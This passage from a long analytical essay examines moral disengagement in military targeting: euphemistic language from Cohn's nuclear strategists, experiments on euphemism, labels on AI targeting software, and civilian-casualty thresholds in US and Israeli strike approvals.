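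People also make such exceptions in hypothetical cases, where they have done nothing and have no guilt to avoid. In Dahl and Waltzer's own research on dilemmas in which one person must die to save five, many participants who accepted the sacrifice still said they felt torn about it. That would be odd if they had to turn off their objection to killing to accept it. Bandura's examples of people without inner conflict include tobacco executives and gun-rights advocates defending themselves in public, but Dahl and Waltzer reply that people in that position would hide any doubts.

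Their last point is that calling something disengagement requires a moral judgment. Bandura says that jurors in death-penalty cases displace responsibility when they describe their duty as following the court's instructions. But that may be an accurate description of their duty. To call it displacement, a researcher must already believe that jurors ought to see themselves as responsible for the death, and no psychological experiment can establish that. Neal and Cramer, in *Moral Disengagement in Legal Judgments*, define moral disengagement as a phenomenon through which people "reason their way toward harming others", which also describes a judge who sentences a murderer after honest reflection.

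Bandura answered in the same journal that theories of moral reasoning are incomplete because they don't explain why people act against what they think is right. He is right that this needs explaining, but it doesn't follow that any particular juror or officer is acting against what they think is right.

The 1975 experiment provides a better answer than the one Bandura gave. Having three people choose a shock instead of one doesn't change how much it hurts or how much the recipient deserves it. Supervisors who were only weighing principles should therefore have chosen the same level alone as in a team, but the supervisors chose higher levels in teams. Some may have counted on their teammates to moderate a harsh choice, but that also leaves responsibility to others. The shocks were meant to improve performance, so the supervisors who escalated them when they weren't working are also hard to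 describe as sincere.

This answer works well for diffusion and displacement of responsibility, but much less well for moral justification, because a good reason for causing harm ought to change what a sincere person does. A sincere person could also find a remark that the victims are rotten people relevant, even if it shouldn't be. An experiment could therefore detect fairly easily whether officers use a machine's recommendation as an excuse. But if the recommendation convinces them that the strike is humane, researchers would first have to find out whether they had good grounds to believe that.

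Dahl and Waltzer's own evidence, from interviews with college students about cheating, also has weaknesses. Nearly all the students said cheating was generally wrong, all of them remembered cheating, and about half said they hadn't thought it was wrong at the time. Dahl and Waltzer take this as a sign of uncertainty and competing obligations, but students who had found an excuse afterwards and come to believe it would say the same thing.

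### Before the act or after it

In Bandura's theory, disengagement comes before the harm and makes it possible. But most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which record what people believe at one moment. Webber notes that research after 1975 mostly measured disengagement and seldom tried to produce it. The standard questionnaire comes from *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996). It has 32 statements for children, four for each mechanism, such as "Kids who get mistreated usually do things that deserve it." Children who agreed more with the statements were more aggressive and felt less guilt. But we can't tell from a child's answers whether his beliefs made him ready to hit someone or he adopted them afterward as an excuse.

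The questionnaire is also bad at telling the mechanisms apart. A single underlying factor can account statistically for the answers to all 32 statements, so children who agree with one kind of excuse tend to agree with the others. The questionnaire is therefore unsuitable for finding out which mechanisms a machine strengthens. Experiments that change the situation distinguish the mechanisms better. In *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* (2020), the same participants responded to several bullying scenarios. Diffusion of responsibility was highest when the bully was conforming to a group, and distortion of consequences was highest when the victim was mean. The differences were small, at most about 0.4 standard deviations.

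Some scholars think that dehumanization often comes after violence. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (2025) describes the sociologist Aliza Luft's argument, based on the Rwandan genocide and the Holocaust among other cases, that dehumanizing talk can justify killing already done and relieve the killers' guilt. Kelman and Hamilton made a similar argument about rage at My Lai. In 2006, Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla tested the idea in the laboratory by examining whether people deny uniquely human emotions to a group that their own group has harmed. Researchers were still testing this hypothesis in 2025.

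Webber used experiments with insects to test whether seeing a victim as less human comes before killing or after it. He changed how human the insects seemed before he asked people to kill them. Across four studies, participants were more willing to kill insects that seemed less human, killed more of them and felt less guilty afterwards, although not every study measured all three. Their ability to justify the killing as moral explained part of the effect. This is good evidence that a change in how people see a victim can come first and make killing easier. It's weaker evidence about people who hold a firm standard against the act, because few people hold one against killing insects.

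Whether an excuse comes before or after a killing matters less when an officer approves strikes every week than when the act happens only once. An excuse the officer finds on Monday night, after a strike has killed a family, is available before Tuesday's strike. The order still matters for preventing the first strike, because if officers adopt their excuses only afterwards, taking the excuses away would make them feel worse about that strike without having stopped it.

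### What a disengaged approval would look like

In the earlier example, a strike on the house at the edge of the market town, with the rocket workshop on its ground floor, is expected to kill four civilians. Suppose the commander wrote down a month earlier that he would accept at most two civilian deaths to destroy a workshop of this kind, and he now approves the strike. To test for moral disengagement, one would first need to observe an approval like this, which breaks the commander's own standard and not just one that a researcher or critic thinks he should hold.

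He may still have changed his mind for a good reason, perhaps because the rockets have become more accurate since he wrote the number. So he should record his reasons before he signs, when they can't be excuses for a strike that has already happened. Someone should also check whether he would still approve the strike if those reasons turned out to be false, because that would mean they weren't why he approved it.

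Next, researchers would change something the commander has agreed in advance shouldn't matter. The file could carry six signatures instead of one, when he knows that the five extra people checked nothing. Or it could include a machine's score that only summarises the phone records his staff have already read to him. The score must add nothing new, because new and reliable information ought to influence him. No commander can decide the same strike twice with a fresh mind, so researchers would need many similar files, with the signatures or scores added at random. If he approves more of the files with the redundant score, how he weighs rockets against lives can't explain the difference.

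Finally, one would have to find out how the commander feels about the strikes. If he is disengaged, he doesn't condemn himself for them, but he does once the useless score or the extra signatures are removed. An officer who despises himself as he signs isn't disengaged, and apparently neither was Meadlo, the private who cried as he fired at My Lai. Asking the commander would not be enough, for the reason Dahl and Waltzer give about tobacco executives. He might be more honest in an anonymous diary.

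If the commander had written "four" a month earlier, and approves strikes at four regardless of how many people have signed or what score is attached, he has judged the strike right. He could be badly mistaken, but moral disengagement wouldn't explain his approval.

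## From the 1980s: the language of nuclear strategy and targeting

Other people choose the words in a strike file before it reaches a commander. After a strike on the invented house with the rocket workshop, an officer might report, "Target serviced at 0410, desired effects achieved, collateral damage within estimate." He could also report that a pilot dropped a bomb at ten past four and killed a man who made rockets, along with four members of his brother's family. Both reports would be accurate. Bandura's theory predicts that staff who use the first kind of language will find it easier to approve the next strike.

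### Cohn's year with the nuclear strategists

The classic study of such language is about nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes Carol Cohn's year among American "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between government, universities and think tanks and supplied the theory behind nuclear strategy. In the summer of 1984, she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop these strategists taught. She couldn't understand how they discussed nuclear war so calmly, so she stayed on at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

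Many of the terms she recorded made the weapons sound harmless. "Clean bombs" released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities. A "surgically clean" strike would hit only the enemy's weapons and command centres, though American government estimates of deaths from such a strike ranged from 2 million to 50 million. A "bus" "delivered" the warheads, which landed in a "footprint". Submarine crews called the compartment that held their missiles "the Christmas tree farm". When analysts talked about killing and survival, they meant the killing and survival of weapons. If one warhead destroyed another from the same side, they called it "fratricide".

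Cohn also heard a lot of sexual imagery. An officer showing visitors round a nuclear submarine asked whether they wanted to "pat the missile". She did not infer the men's motives from this talk, because the images came from a wider culture. She liked many of the men and thought them unusually decent, so she looked for an explanation in how the language worked.

She then learned to speak the language. The acronyms were fun to say, and mastering them gave her a feeling of control. The more she used the language, the less nuclear war frightened her. She had resolved to keep the victims in mind, but found she could talk about the weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn.

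### The weapon as the point of reference

Cohn came to doubt that euphemism was the main problem with how strategists talked about nuclear weapons. If it were, planners would think differently as soon as they had to say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage". She thought more vivid words might help a little, but that the strategists' whole system of ideas left people out. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute whose 1987 conference produced a version of her paper, however, summarises her argument as one about euphemistic and chauvinistic language that let strategists put off facing the weapons' consequences.

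Her best example is a 1985 magazine article about a hypothetical case in which the United States and the Soviet Union had only single-warhead missiles. Destroying one enemy missile in its silo takes about two warheads. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires them all destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. The article concluded that the aggressor would end up worse off than its victim. Yet perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated the victim's territory and left the attacker's untouched. Cohn could make sense of the conclusion only by asking who or what the theory was about. It was about the weapons, and the attacker was worse off because it had fewer of them.

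Cohn's main finding is that people who spoke the language fluently could discuss how many missiles would survive an attack, but had no way to ask within it whether the attack was worth the deaths. The vocabulary did not include the word "peace". The nearest term was "strategic stability", which meant a balance between weapons systems. This goes beyond euphemistic labelling, because the calculations did not include the harm under any name. An analyst could do them with scrupulous honesty and never reach a point where his conscience might object. Bauman made a similar claim about officials who saw no moral problem in their own tasks.

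The arithmetic is useful even to someone who cares only about preventing deaths. It shows that single-warhead missiles give neither side a reason to strike first, whereas a missile with ten warheads could destroy five enemy missiles, which gives its owner a reason to fire early. Leaving people out of the calculation does no harm if somebody considers them before deciding how to act on the result.

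Cohn found it hard to take this second step among the strategists. When she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. They didn't think moral questions were invalid, but they considered them separate from their work and outside their expertise. People could ask such questions, but they lost their standing as experts when they did. Some insiders also rejected the theory. A former Pentagon target analyst told Cohn that plans for a "limited nuclear war" were ridiculous, because both sides would use everything they had.

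Cohn was one observer who opposed the policy, and much of her evidence is her own changing state of mind. She had no comparison group of people who learned the same facts in plain English, so familiarity with the subject, rather than the language, may have calmed her. She also suspected that the language mostly provided cover for decisions people had made for other reasons. If so, the language might explain how the strategists lived with nuclear weapons, but not why the weapons existed.

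### Seven words from a targeting headquarters

Targeting staff use similar vocabulary for strikes that actually take place. "Neutralising", "effects" and "collateral damage" have fairly exact meanings in doctrine. The other words in the table are mostly the working language of staffs and crews.

| Word | What it means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target package | The file of intelligence and plans for one target; the nearest formal term is "target folder" | Anyone the staff didn't know about, such as guests in the house |
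| Servicing a target | Attacking a target that is on the list | The violence, and the people inside |
| Prosecuting a target | Carrying the work on a target through to an attack | Which part of that work is the killing |
| Neutralising | Making an enemy unable to interfere with an operation | Whether he is dead, wounded, captured or cut off |
| Effects | The physical or psychological results that a commander wants | Results that nobody planned or measured |
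| Collateral damage | Unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that are not lawful targets | Any difference between a dead child and a broken wall |
| Jackpot | A strike hit the person it was meant for | Anyone else it hit, and whether he was the right person to choose |

The Pentagon added a definition of collateral damage to its official dictionary in January 2002, many years after Cohn heard the phrase. According to an extract in The Village Voice's *Greater Vocabulary for Greater World Power!*, the entry also described this harm as lawful unless it outweighs the military gain the attacker expects, which is roughly the proportionality rule. The definition therefore came with a justification for the harm.

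The words "not lawful targets" also exclude some of the harm civilians suffer when infrastructure is destroyed. A bridge or power station that an army also uses can be a military objective, and its destruction then doesn't count as civilian harm, however many civilians depended on it. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, criticizes counting only casualties and damage to civilian objects.

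Bandura lists "jackpot" with other terms from games and sport. "Touchdown" also means a successful drone strike, and a "baseball card" is the summary of intelligence that places a suspect on a watchlist. The sporting terms hide a death and also present it as a win. Bandura counts "signature strike" as a euphemism too.

### Hiding harm, saving time and removing the actor

Some of these words hide the harm. A reader can read "collateral damage: 4" without picturing anybody. This is euphemistic labelling in Bandura's sense, and it can turn into distortion of consequences if the reader forgets what the number counts.

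Such terms also save trained people time. An assessor who reads "desired effects achieved" knows that the strike met criteria that would take a page to write out. People can use the phrase without morally disengaging, just as a surgeon who writes "BKA" for a below-knee amputation still knows that she is removing someone's leg.

A different problem arises when a sentence leaves out the person who acted. "Target serviced" doesn't mention who dropped the bomb, and "the strike resulted in four deaths" makes the strike seem to have acted by itself. Such sentences make it easier to displace or diffuse responsibility, even if they describe the harm plainly. "Four children were killed" is clear about the result but doesn't mention who did it, whereas "I neutralised him" is vague about the result, but the speaker takes responsibility for it.

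These differences matter because they require different remedies. If the wording hides the harm, the report should state who died and how. If the wording hides who acted, the report should name the officer who approved the strike. Crews could keep their abbreviations with either change.

### Experiments on euphemism

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested mild and harsh words for the same act on 1,906 people in the United States. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, reports that participants read short statements about what somebody had done, worded either mildly or harshly. For example, some read that Emily worked "at a meat processing plant" and others that she worked "at a slaughterhouse". Other pairs included "enhanced interrogation" and "torture", and "neutralizing" and "killing".

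Participants approved of the actions more when they read the milder words. They also judged both versions largely truthful, and thought people who used either version were considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. An officer who writes "neutralised" therefore gets some of the benefit of a lie with little damage to his reputation. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) reports a similar result from another team, whose participants supported the same practices less when they were called "torture" than when they were called "enhanced interrogation".

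Readers may take the milder word to describe a different act. Someone who reads that a soldier neutralised an enemy could reasonably think the enemy was captured, and approving of a capture is no sign of moral disengagement. Walker and his colleagues therefore gave some participants factual details of what had happened. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, Walker's 2023 thesis, reports that knowing more reduced the influence of the words but didn't eliminate it. The remaining influence is better evidence for Bandura's theory, because readers who know the facts have less reason to let the word change their judgement. It is also the influence that matters for a commander, who has the whole file.

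In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026), 38 people read 40 short stories in which only a key word changed. In one story, a doctor asked a blood donor about his HIV status, and the donor decided either to "lie" or to "conceal it". Participants rated the violations at 4.09 out of 5 with the direct word, 3.61 with the euphemism, and 0.74 when the word described acceptable behaviour. The euphemism lowered the rating by about a seventh of the gap between the direct word and acceptable behaviour. Participants still thought the donor had done wrong, and concealing something is arguably not as bad as lying about it.

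The researchers also recorded brain activity. The direct words produced a larger response about half a second after they appeared, at a stage linked to working out the meaning of a whole sentence. An earlier response, linked to recognising a word and fitting it into its context, didn't differ reliably. This suggests that readers understood the euphemism well enough but reacted less strongly to what it implied. The team also cites earlier experiments with 3,081 people, in which euphemisms for bribery and fraud still had an effect after participants read an accurate description.

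*Human or not?* (Utych, 2021) tested the effect of sanitised language about war. In 2014, Utych asked 288 American students how far they agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave half of them sanitised versions. Agreement that the United States should do whatever it takes to capture al-Qaeda leaders averaged 4.59, but 3.62 when the statement added "even if this leads to the death of civilians". This was the largest difference among the three statements, and it came from omitting the civilian deaths rather than describing them in milder words.

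Actual euphemisms had less effect. Students agreed slightly less strongly that the country should do everything possible to minimise "the elimination of non-combatant targets" (5.54) than that it should minimise "the killing of foreign civilians" (5.95), and the difference was statistically weak once Utych allowed for their politics. Replacing "civilian casualties" with "collateral damage", the phrase that critics of military language quote most often, made no difference to their views (4.58 against 4.63). Utych suggests that the public learned what "collateral damage" meant during the 1991 Gulf War.

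His results fit Cohn's later view better than her first impression. The strategists' calculations did not include the deaths at all, and the students' opinions changed most when the deaths were left out.

### Does it work on the people who use the words?

The participants in these experiments were readers judging what other people had done or might do. Gusterson (2014) writes that euphemism "dulls the spiritual pain of those whose job it is to inflict physical pain", which is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Wording had less effect when readers had more information, and an interrogator in the room with a prisoner has far more information than a reader choosing between two phrases.

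Words also lose their original associations. A deadline was once a line around a prison camp beyond which guards shot prisoners, but few people think of that when an essay is due. "Servicing" may likewise have become an ordinary word for attack among people who hear it every day. Other newcomers to nuclear strategy told Cohn that they soon stopped noticing the language and came to think it wasn't the problem. They may have been right, or they may have stopped noticing the words because the deaths no longer troubled them, and their own accounts aren't enough to tell which.

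Some euphemisms don't work, as the title of *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* suggests. So a word's mild sound is not enough to show that it affects anybody.

Crews also have a practical reason to use fixed terms. When an aircraft has fuel for only a few more minutes over a target, its crew and the controller on the ground must mean the same thing by every word. Plainer words could get people killed if allies understood them differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DoD Terminology Program* states that the purpose of standard terms is mutual understanding within the Defense Department and with allies. Allies can find it hard to agree even on a basic word like "target". NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines it broadly enough to include people whose attitudes a commander wants to change, and the United States recorded a formal reservation because its own definition is narrower.

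Official language can also be blunt. American doctrine uses the term "kill box" for what it defines, in milder words, as an area of airspace and ground in which aircraft may attack with less coordination than usual.

### When officials praise lethality

In September 2025, when President Trump renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". American officials have continued to praise lethality openly in 2026. Someone who needed to hide from himself that soldiers kill people would be unlikely to choose that word, so people can support or order lethal force without relying on euphemism.

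Moral justification explains it better, because an official who believes in the mission can be proud of how deadly his forces are. Utych's second experiment also suggests that harsh language can win support. Participants who read a text that dehumanized terrorists favoured military intervention more strongly than those who read a milder text. He excluded nearly half of the 1,106 people he recruited, mostly because they rushed or didn't believe the text, but the result for intervention held when he included them.

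Even so, "lethality" resembles the language Cohn studied, because it is a property of a weapon or a force and can be praised without mentioning anybody who died. Cohn also heard plenty of boasting. In *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, Musgrave returns to her article for a course on nuclear weapons, prompted by seeing Trump balance nuclear strategy with a night of cage fighting in Florida. Boasting and euphemism can coexist in one organisation. A minister can promise lethality in a speech while his staff record "effects" on the form read by the officer approving the strike.

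### Labels in the software

Most targeting terms are older than the software that now displays them. Analysts "nominated" targets long before a machine could. But when a programmer puts the word on a screen, every user sees it on every file before reading anything about the person. An officer in conversation can say "the family upstairs", but if the software's menu has no entry for a family, the officer has to add a note that the next user may not open. The officials Arendt described also had to follow language rules, but a clerk could break them when writing a document.

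The label on a system's output could influence whether an officer approves a strike. "Recommendation" implies that something has weighed the case and favours a strike, so an officer may feel he has to explain declining it. If the same output were labelled "pattern match, unverified", the officer who approved it would have more to explain. "Nomination" implies that more checks will follow, which could encourage each user to rely on the next. "Recommended by system" mentions only the system, although people chose the data and set the threshold. These guesses follow from Bandura's account of displaced and diffused responsibility, but none of the experiments on euphemism tested them.

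Users can still invent their own words. "Garbage targets" was Israeli officers' slang, not a label from the systems they called the Gospel and Lavender. Such slang is evidence of how users talk about the people on the list, while an official label may only show what a designer thought was clear.

Fixed labels are easier to test than the words officers use with one another, because a programmer can assign the labels at random. In a training exercise, half the files for houses like the one with the rocket workshop could carry the label "recommended target", and the other half "pattern match, unverified". As with the redundant score, the officers would have to know beforehand that the label adds no information.

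The exercise should also vary how the screen describes the people in the house. Some officers would see "collateral damage: 4", some would see "four civilians killed", and some would see the four people's ages and where in the house they sleep. The ages and sleeping places add information, so a change in approvals wouldn't by itself prove that officers had been disengaged before. But if approvals fell only when those details appeared, rewriting the labels would do little good, and the designers would need to add the details to the screen.

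## From 2003: civilian-casualty limits expressed as numbers

The "4" in "collateral damage: 4" comes from a worksheet that American staff fill in as part of collateral damage estimation, their procedure for predicting how a strike will harm civilians. An officer can then compare the result with a casualty threshold, the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which he may approve a strike without asking a superior. A threshold could restrain the officer or spare him from thinking about the deaths. To tell which, we need to know what the number measures and what happens to strikes that exceed it.

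### Five levels and one multiplication

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an unclassified Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, describes the method. Analysts work through up to five levels. At most levels, they compare the reach of a weapon's effects with the distance to the nearest civilian person or building. If nothing civilian is within reach, the result is "low" and they can normally stop. Otherwise, the result is "high" and they go on to the next level, which further restricts the choice of weapon.

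At Level 1, analysts confirm what the target is and draw a zone around it wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional American weapon. They search the zone for homes, schools, hospitals, human shields and chemical hazards, normally using images no more than 90 days old. At Level 2, they narrow the choice to a class of weapon, for example by asking whether the target is big enough to hit with an unguided bomb. At Level 3, they consider a particular warhead and fuze. At these levels, the zone's radius is the distance beyond which a person standing in the open in summer clothes has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound.

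Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors. Bombs must explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The radius now depends on how well neighbouring buildings resist blast. Staff can also move the aimpoint or change the direction the bomb comes from.

Up to this point nobody has estimated how many people the strike would hurt. Staff do that only at Level 5, when they have run out of ways to avoid harm or when the target itself also has a civilian use. For each affected building they calculate:

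casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table with a row for each type of building and columns for day, night and special events. Slum housing and middle-class housing have separate rows. Each regional command fills in its own table, and the published one is blank. The casualty factor is 1.0 for people outdoors, for people in a target with a civilian use, and for buildings that extend into the inner half of the weapon's radius. It is 0.25 for buildings that extend only into the outer half. Staff add the results together, include any known human shields, and round up.

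They then compare the total with the threshold in the rules of engagement, which the Americans call the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The strike is "Level 5 Low" if the total is at or below the cutoff and "Level 5 High" if it is above. A Level 5 High strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority.

"Low" therefore means that a strike is expected to hurt no more civilians than the cutoff allows. If the cutoff is 20, a strike expected to hurt 20 civilians is "Low". If commanders raise the cutoff to 30, a strike expected to hurt 29 becomes "Low" as well, although nothing about the house or the bomb has changed. An officer who sees only the label could easily think it means that few people will be hurt.

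### A house by day and by night

Suppose an enemy commander runs his headquarters from the ground floor of a three-storey house, and several families live above him. The house has 6,000 square feet of floor space. Half of a neighbour's house, measuring 1,000 square feet, also lies in the outer part of the bomb's radius. The local population-density table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four at night. These figures are invented.

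| | Affected area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target house | 6,000 | 1.0 | 12 | 24 |
| Neighbour's house | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total, rounded up | | | 13 | 25 |

With a limit of 20, the officer may approve a daytime strike alone but needs a superior's approval to strike at night. If the enemy commander is there at both times, the officer has a good reason to strike by day, and the limit may spare about a dozen people.

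The result also depends heavily on the table's density figure, which nobody has checked for this house. If the table gave 3.2 people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate would be exactly 20 and the officer could approve the strike himself. At 3.3, the estimate would round up to 21 and he would need his superior's approval.

### What the estimate leaves out

Journalists usually describe the threshold as a number of deaths, but the estimate on the American worksheet includes people killed or injured. An estimate of 20 could consist mostly of wounded people, so American figures aren't strictly comparable with limits on deaths alone.

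The estimate also omits people whose presence staff can't predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. It assumes the bomb works and lands where it should. In a later version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) add that the estimate doesn't cover secondary explosions, such as those of stored weapons set off by the bomb. In the earlier example of a family living above a rocket workshop, the rockets could kill people not counted on the worksheet. Unavoidable damage to a civilian power line counts as "Level 5 Low" if nothing else civilian is at risk, and the formula doesn't include patients whose ventilators lose power.

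The most serious omission is the chance of attacking the wrong target, so the arithmetic can be correct even when there is no enemy in the house. In both versions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that misidentification causes most incidents of collateral damage.

When time is short, aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a spoken estimate instead, which the 2015 version calls "a degraded mode". Most guns that are aimed directly need no estimate.

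The Joint Chiefs acknowledge these limits. They say staff should never present the result as a precise "casualty count", and that commanders must weigh it with other factors. Similarly, the CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, describes its method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

### Thirty, zero and ten

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American threshold for civilian deaths in a strike was 30. Marc Garlasco, who worked on high-value targets at the Pentagon, said that a strike on Saddam Hussein that would kill up to 29 people was "not a problem". At 30, he said, staff had to go to President George W. Bush or Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The interview appears in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*.

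Requiring Rumsfeld's approval doesn't seem to have stopped many strikes. Business Insider also quotes the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who cites an American air force general as saying that commanders had asked for this approval at least fifty times and were never refused. They may have submitted only the strikes they expected him to approve, in which case the threshold could have discouraged others.

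Human Rights Watch examined the war's fifty acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders, which may or may not be the same fifty. None of them killed its target, and together they killed and injured dozens of civilians. The Americans had located the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave coordinates accurate only to within 100 metres, so a caller could have been anywhere in an area of 31,400 square metres.

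These failures show that a threshold accounts for a strike's expected harm but not its expected benefit. Risking thirty civilian lives for a near-certain chance of killing Saddam Hussein is very different from risking thirty for a one-in-ten chance, but the casualty estimate is the same for both strikes.

American commanders later became stricter in Afghanistan. Stanley McChrystal, who had signed the 2009 instruction in Washington, took command there that summer and restricted air strikes on houses because he believed civilian deaths were helping the enemy. In the war's later years, the civilian-casualty threshold for planned strikes was reportedly one or zero.

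The campaign against Islamic State also began with strict limits. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes an official report that found a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, had violated a threshold written as "NCV = 0". From autumn 2015, the commander of the air war could approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians without asking Central Command, the headquarters above him. Common Dreams (2016), citing USA Today, reports that American officials admitted the looser rules were killing more civilians. The rules may not explain the whole increase. According to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), they changed as the strategy shifted to recapturing Ramadi and putting pressure on Raqqa, and strikes in cities tend to kill more civilians under any rules.

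The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports. Staff still refer strikes upward under criteria set for each region, but outsiders can't easily check them because the current estimation instruction is classified. Staff also still learn the arithmetic, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's August syllabus for their estimation course lists the casualty worksheet among its materials (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026).

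### Gaza from October 2023

In April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that, early in the war in Gaza, the army had allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths per strike on junior militants, including men selected by the Lavender system. They said it had several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander.

The New York Times published an investigation in December 2024, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the newspaper found that immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army gave mid-ranking officers authority to order strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. As Nukta also reports, the officers could bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when the fighters were alone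 outside.

The American limit of 29 in Iraq applied to one man, Saddam Hussein. Israel's limit of 20 was lower, but it applied to the lowest ranks of Hamas, which had tens of thousands of fighters. The number of civilians a limit puts at risk therefore depends at least as much on how many targets it covers as on the figure itself.

The newspaper's *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* shows the effect by citing the monitoring group Airwars, which counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count shows that strikes near the limit were common. It doesn't show that officers broke the limit, because the limit applied to the civilian deaths they expected, and some of the dead may have been fighters.

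The Israeli army confirmed that it had changed its rules. According to JTA, it replied that it had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law", and that Hamas places itself among civilians. If Hamas does so, more civilians will be near any target, whatever the rules are. But proportionality has no fixed number. Whether 20 deaths are excessive for one junior fighter depends on what killing him would achieve, so a general assurance of legality can't settle it.

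### A thousand strikes that all pass

Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill five civilians, under a limit of 20 per strike. Every strike is well below the limit, so no officer has to ask a superior. The expected total is 5,000 deaths, but no step in the process adds it up. The analyst fills in one worksheet, the officer compares one estimate with one limit, and the lawyer applies the rule of proportionality to one attack at a time.

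Governments may count the dead after a campaign. The Department of War, for example, reports the civilian casualties of American operations in 2025, including only incidents it judges more likely than not to have happened. A report like this can affect the next campaign, but it comes too late to stop any strikes in the campaign it covers.

Ynet reports that an order of 8 October 2023 limited the total number of civilians that Israeli strikes in Gaza could put at risk to 500 a day, and that the army dropped this limit two days later. At five expected deaths per strike, the cap would allow 100 strikes a day, so the 1,000 strikes would take at least ten days. Army sources said the cap had been a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the West Point military academy, warned that mid-level officers might have read it as a daily quota of deaths they were allowed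 to cause. The cap could have been meant as a precaution and still been read as a quota, since an officer who has used only 200 of the 500 by the evening may feel that he has room for more.

Even if each of the 1,000 strikes was justified on its own, their military advantage may not add up the way the 5,000 deaths do. If the enemy replaces each junior fighter within a week, killing 1,000 of them may achieve far less than 1,000 times what each officer expected from one strike. People can notice this only by comparing what the whole campaign achieved with all the deaths it caused, and a limit on each strike never prompts anyone to make that comparison.

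### From "is this excessive?" to "is this under the limit?"

A threshold determines only who may approve a strike, and the officer must still judge whether the expected deaths would be excessive. But the threshold makes displacement of responsibility easier, because he can tell himself that the people who set it at 20 had already decided that 13 deaths were acceptable.

The wording of the American instruction shows how easily that judgement can be left out. The last of the method's five basic questions is whether the harm would be excessive for the expected advantage *and* whether the decision must go to a higher level. In both 2009 and 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeated only the second half of this question when describing Level 5. Both versions restate the legal duty a few lines later, so the omission is probably careless drafting, but a tired officer could easily make the same one.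 Deciding whether 13 lives are too many for one headquarters is slow, unpleasant and always open to dispute, unlike checking that 13 is less than 20.

An officer who would normally refuse to kill more than five civilians for such a target, but approves 13 because the limit is 20, may be morally disengaged. The officer may instead trust, perhaps wrongly, that experienced people chose the limit carefully.

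The limit also allows an advantageous comparison for every strike below it, since 13 civilian casualties look restrained next to 20. Above the limit, the officer and the defence secretary can each shift responsibility to the other. The officer leaves the decision to the secretary, who assumes that so many careful people wouldn't have sent him a bad strike.

Distortion of consequences should become harder, though, because an officer who has read "13" can't honestly say later that he expected no harm.

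### The case for having a number

A threshold is meant to send hard cases to someone with more authority and, ideally, more time. Without one, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike that would kill 60 people if he thought it justified. A limit of zero is demanding because any strike expected to harm a civilian requires a superior's consent.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended cutoff values after the Pentagon dropped them. She told Defense Daily that without one "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for discussing how many deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is rigorous. But even a rigorous estimate only predicts how many people will be hurt, and somebody still has to decide how many would be acceptable.

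A written number also lets other people check what officers did. Because the limit was zero, investigators could find that the Hatra strike broke the rules. An order containing the figure 20 allowed The New York Times to show that Israel had loosened its policy. If officers had only been told to use good judgement, both findings would have been much harder to prove.

Auditors with access to the files could also look for estimates that cluster just below the limit. If 19s and 20s are far more common than 21s and 22s, staff are adjusting strikes or estimates to fit the rule. They may be choosing smaller bombs or safer hours, which would put fewer civilians at risk, or they may be choosing whichever assumptions produce a passing figure. The American method leaves some room for the latter, since analysts may base the calculation on either the nearest neighbouring building or the weakest, and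 the choice can change the estimate. Comparing the estimates with the number of people later found dead would help auditors tell which is happening.

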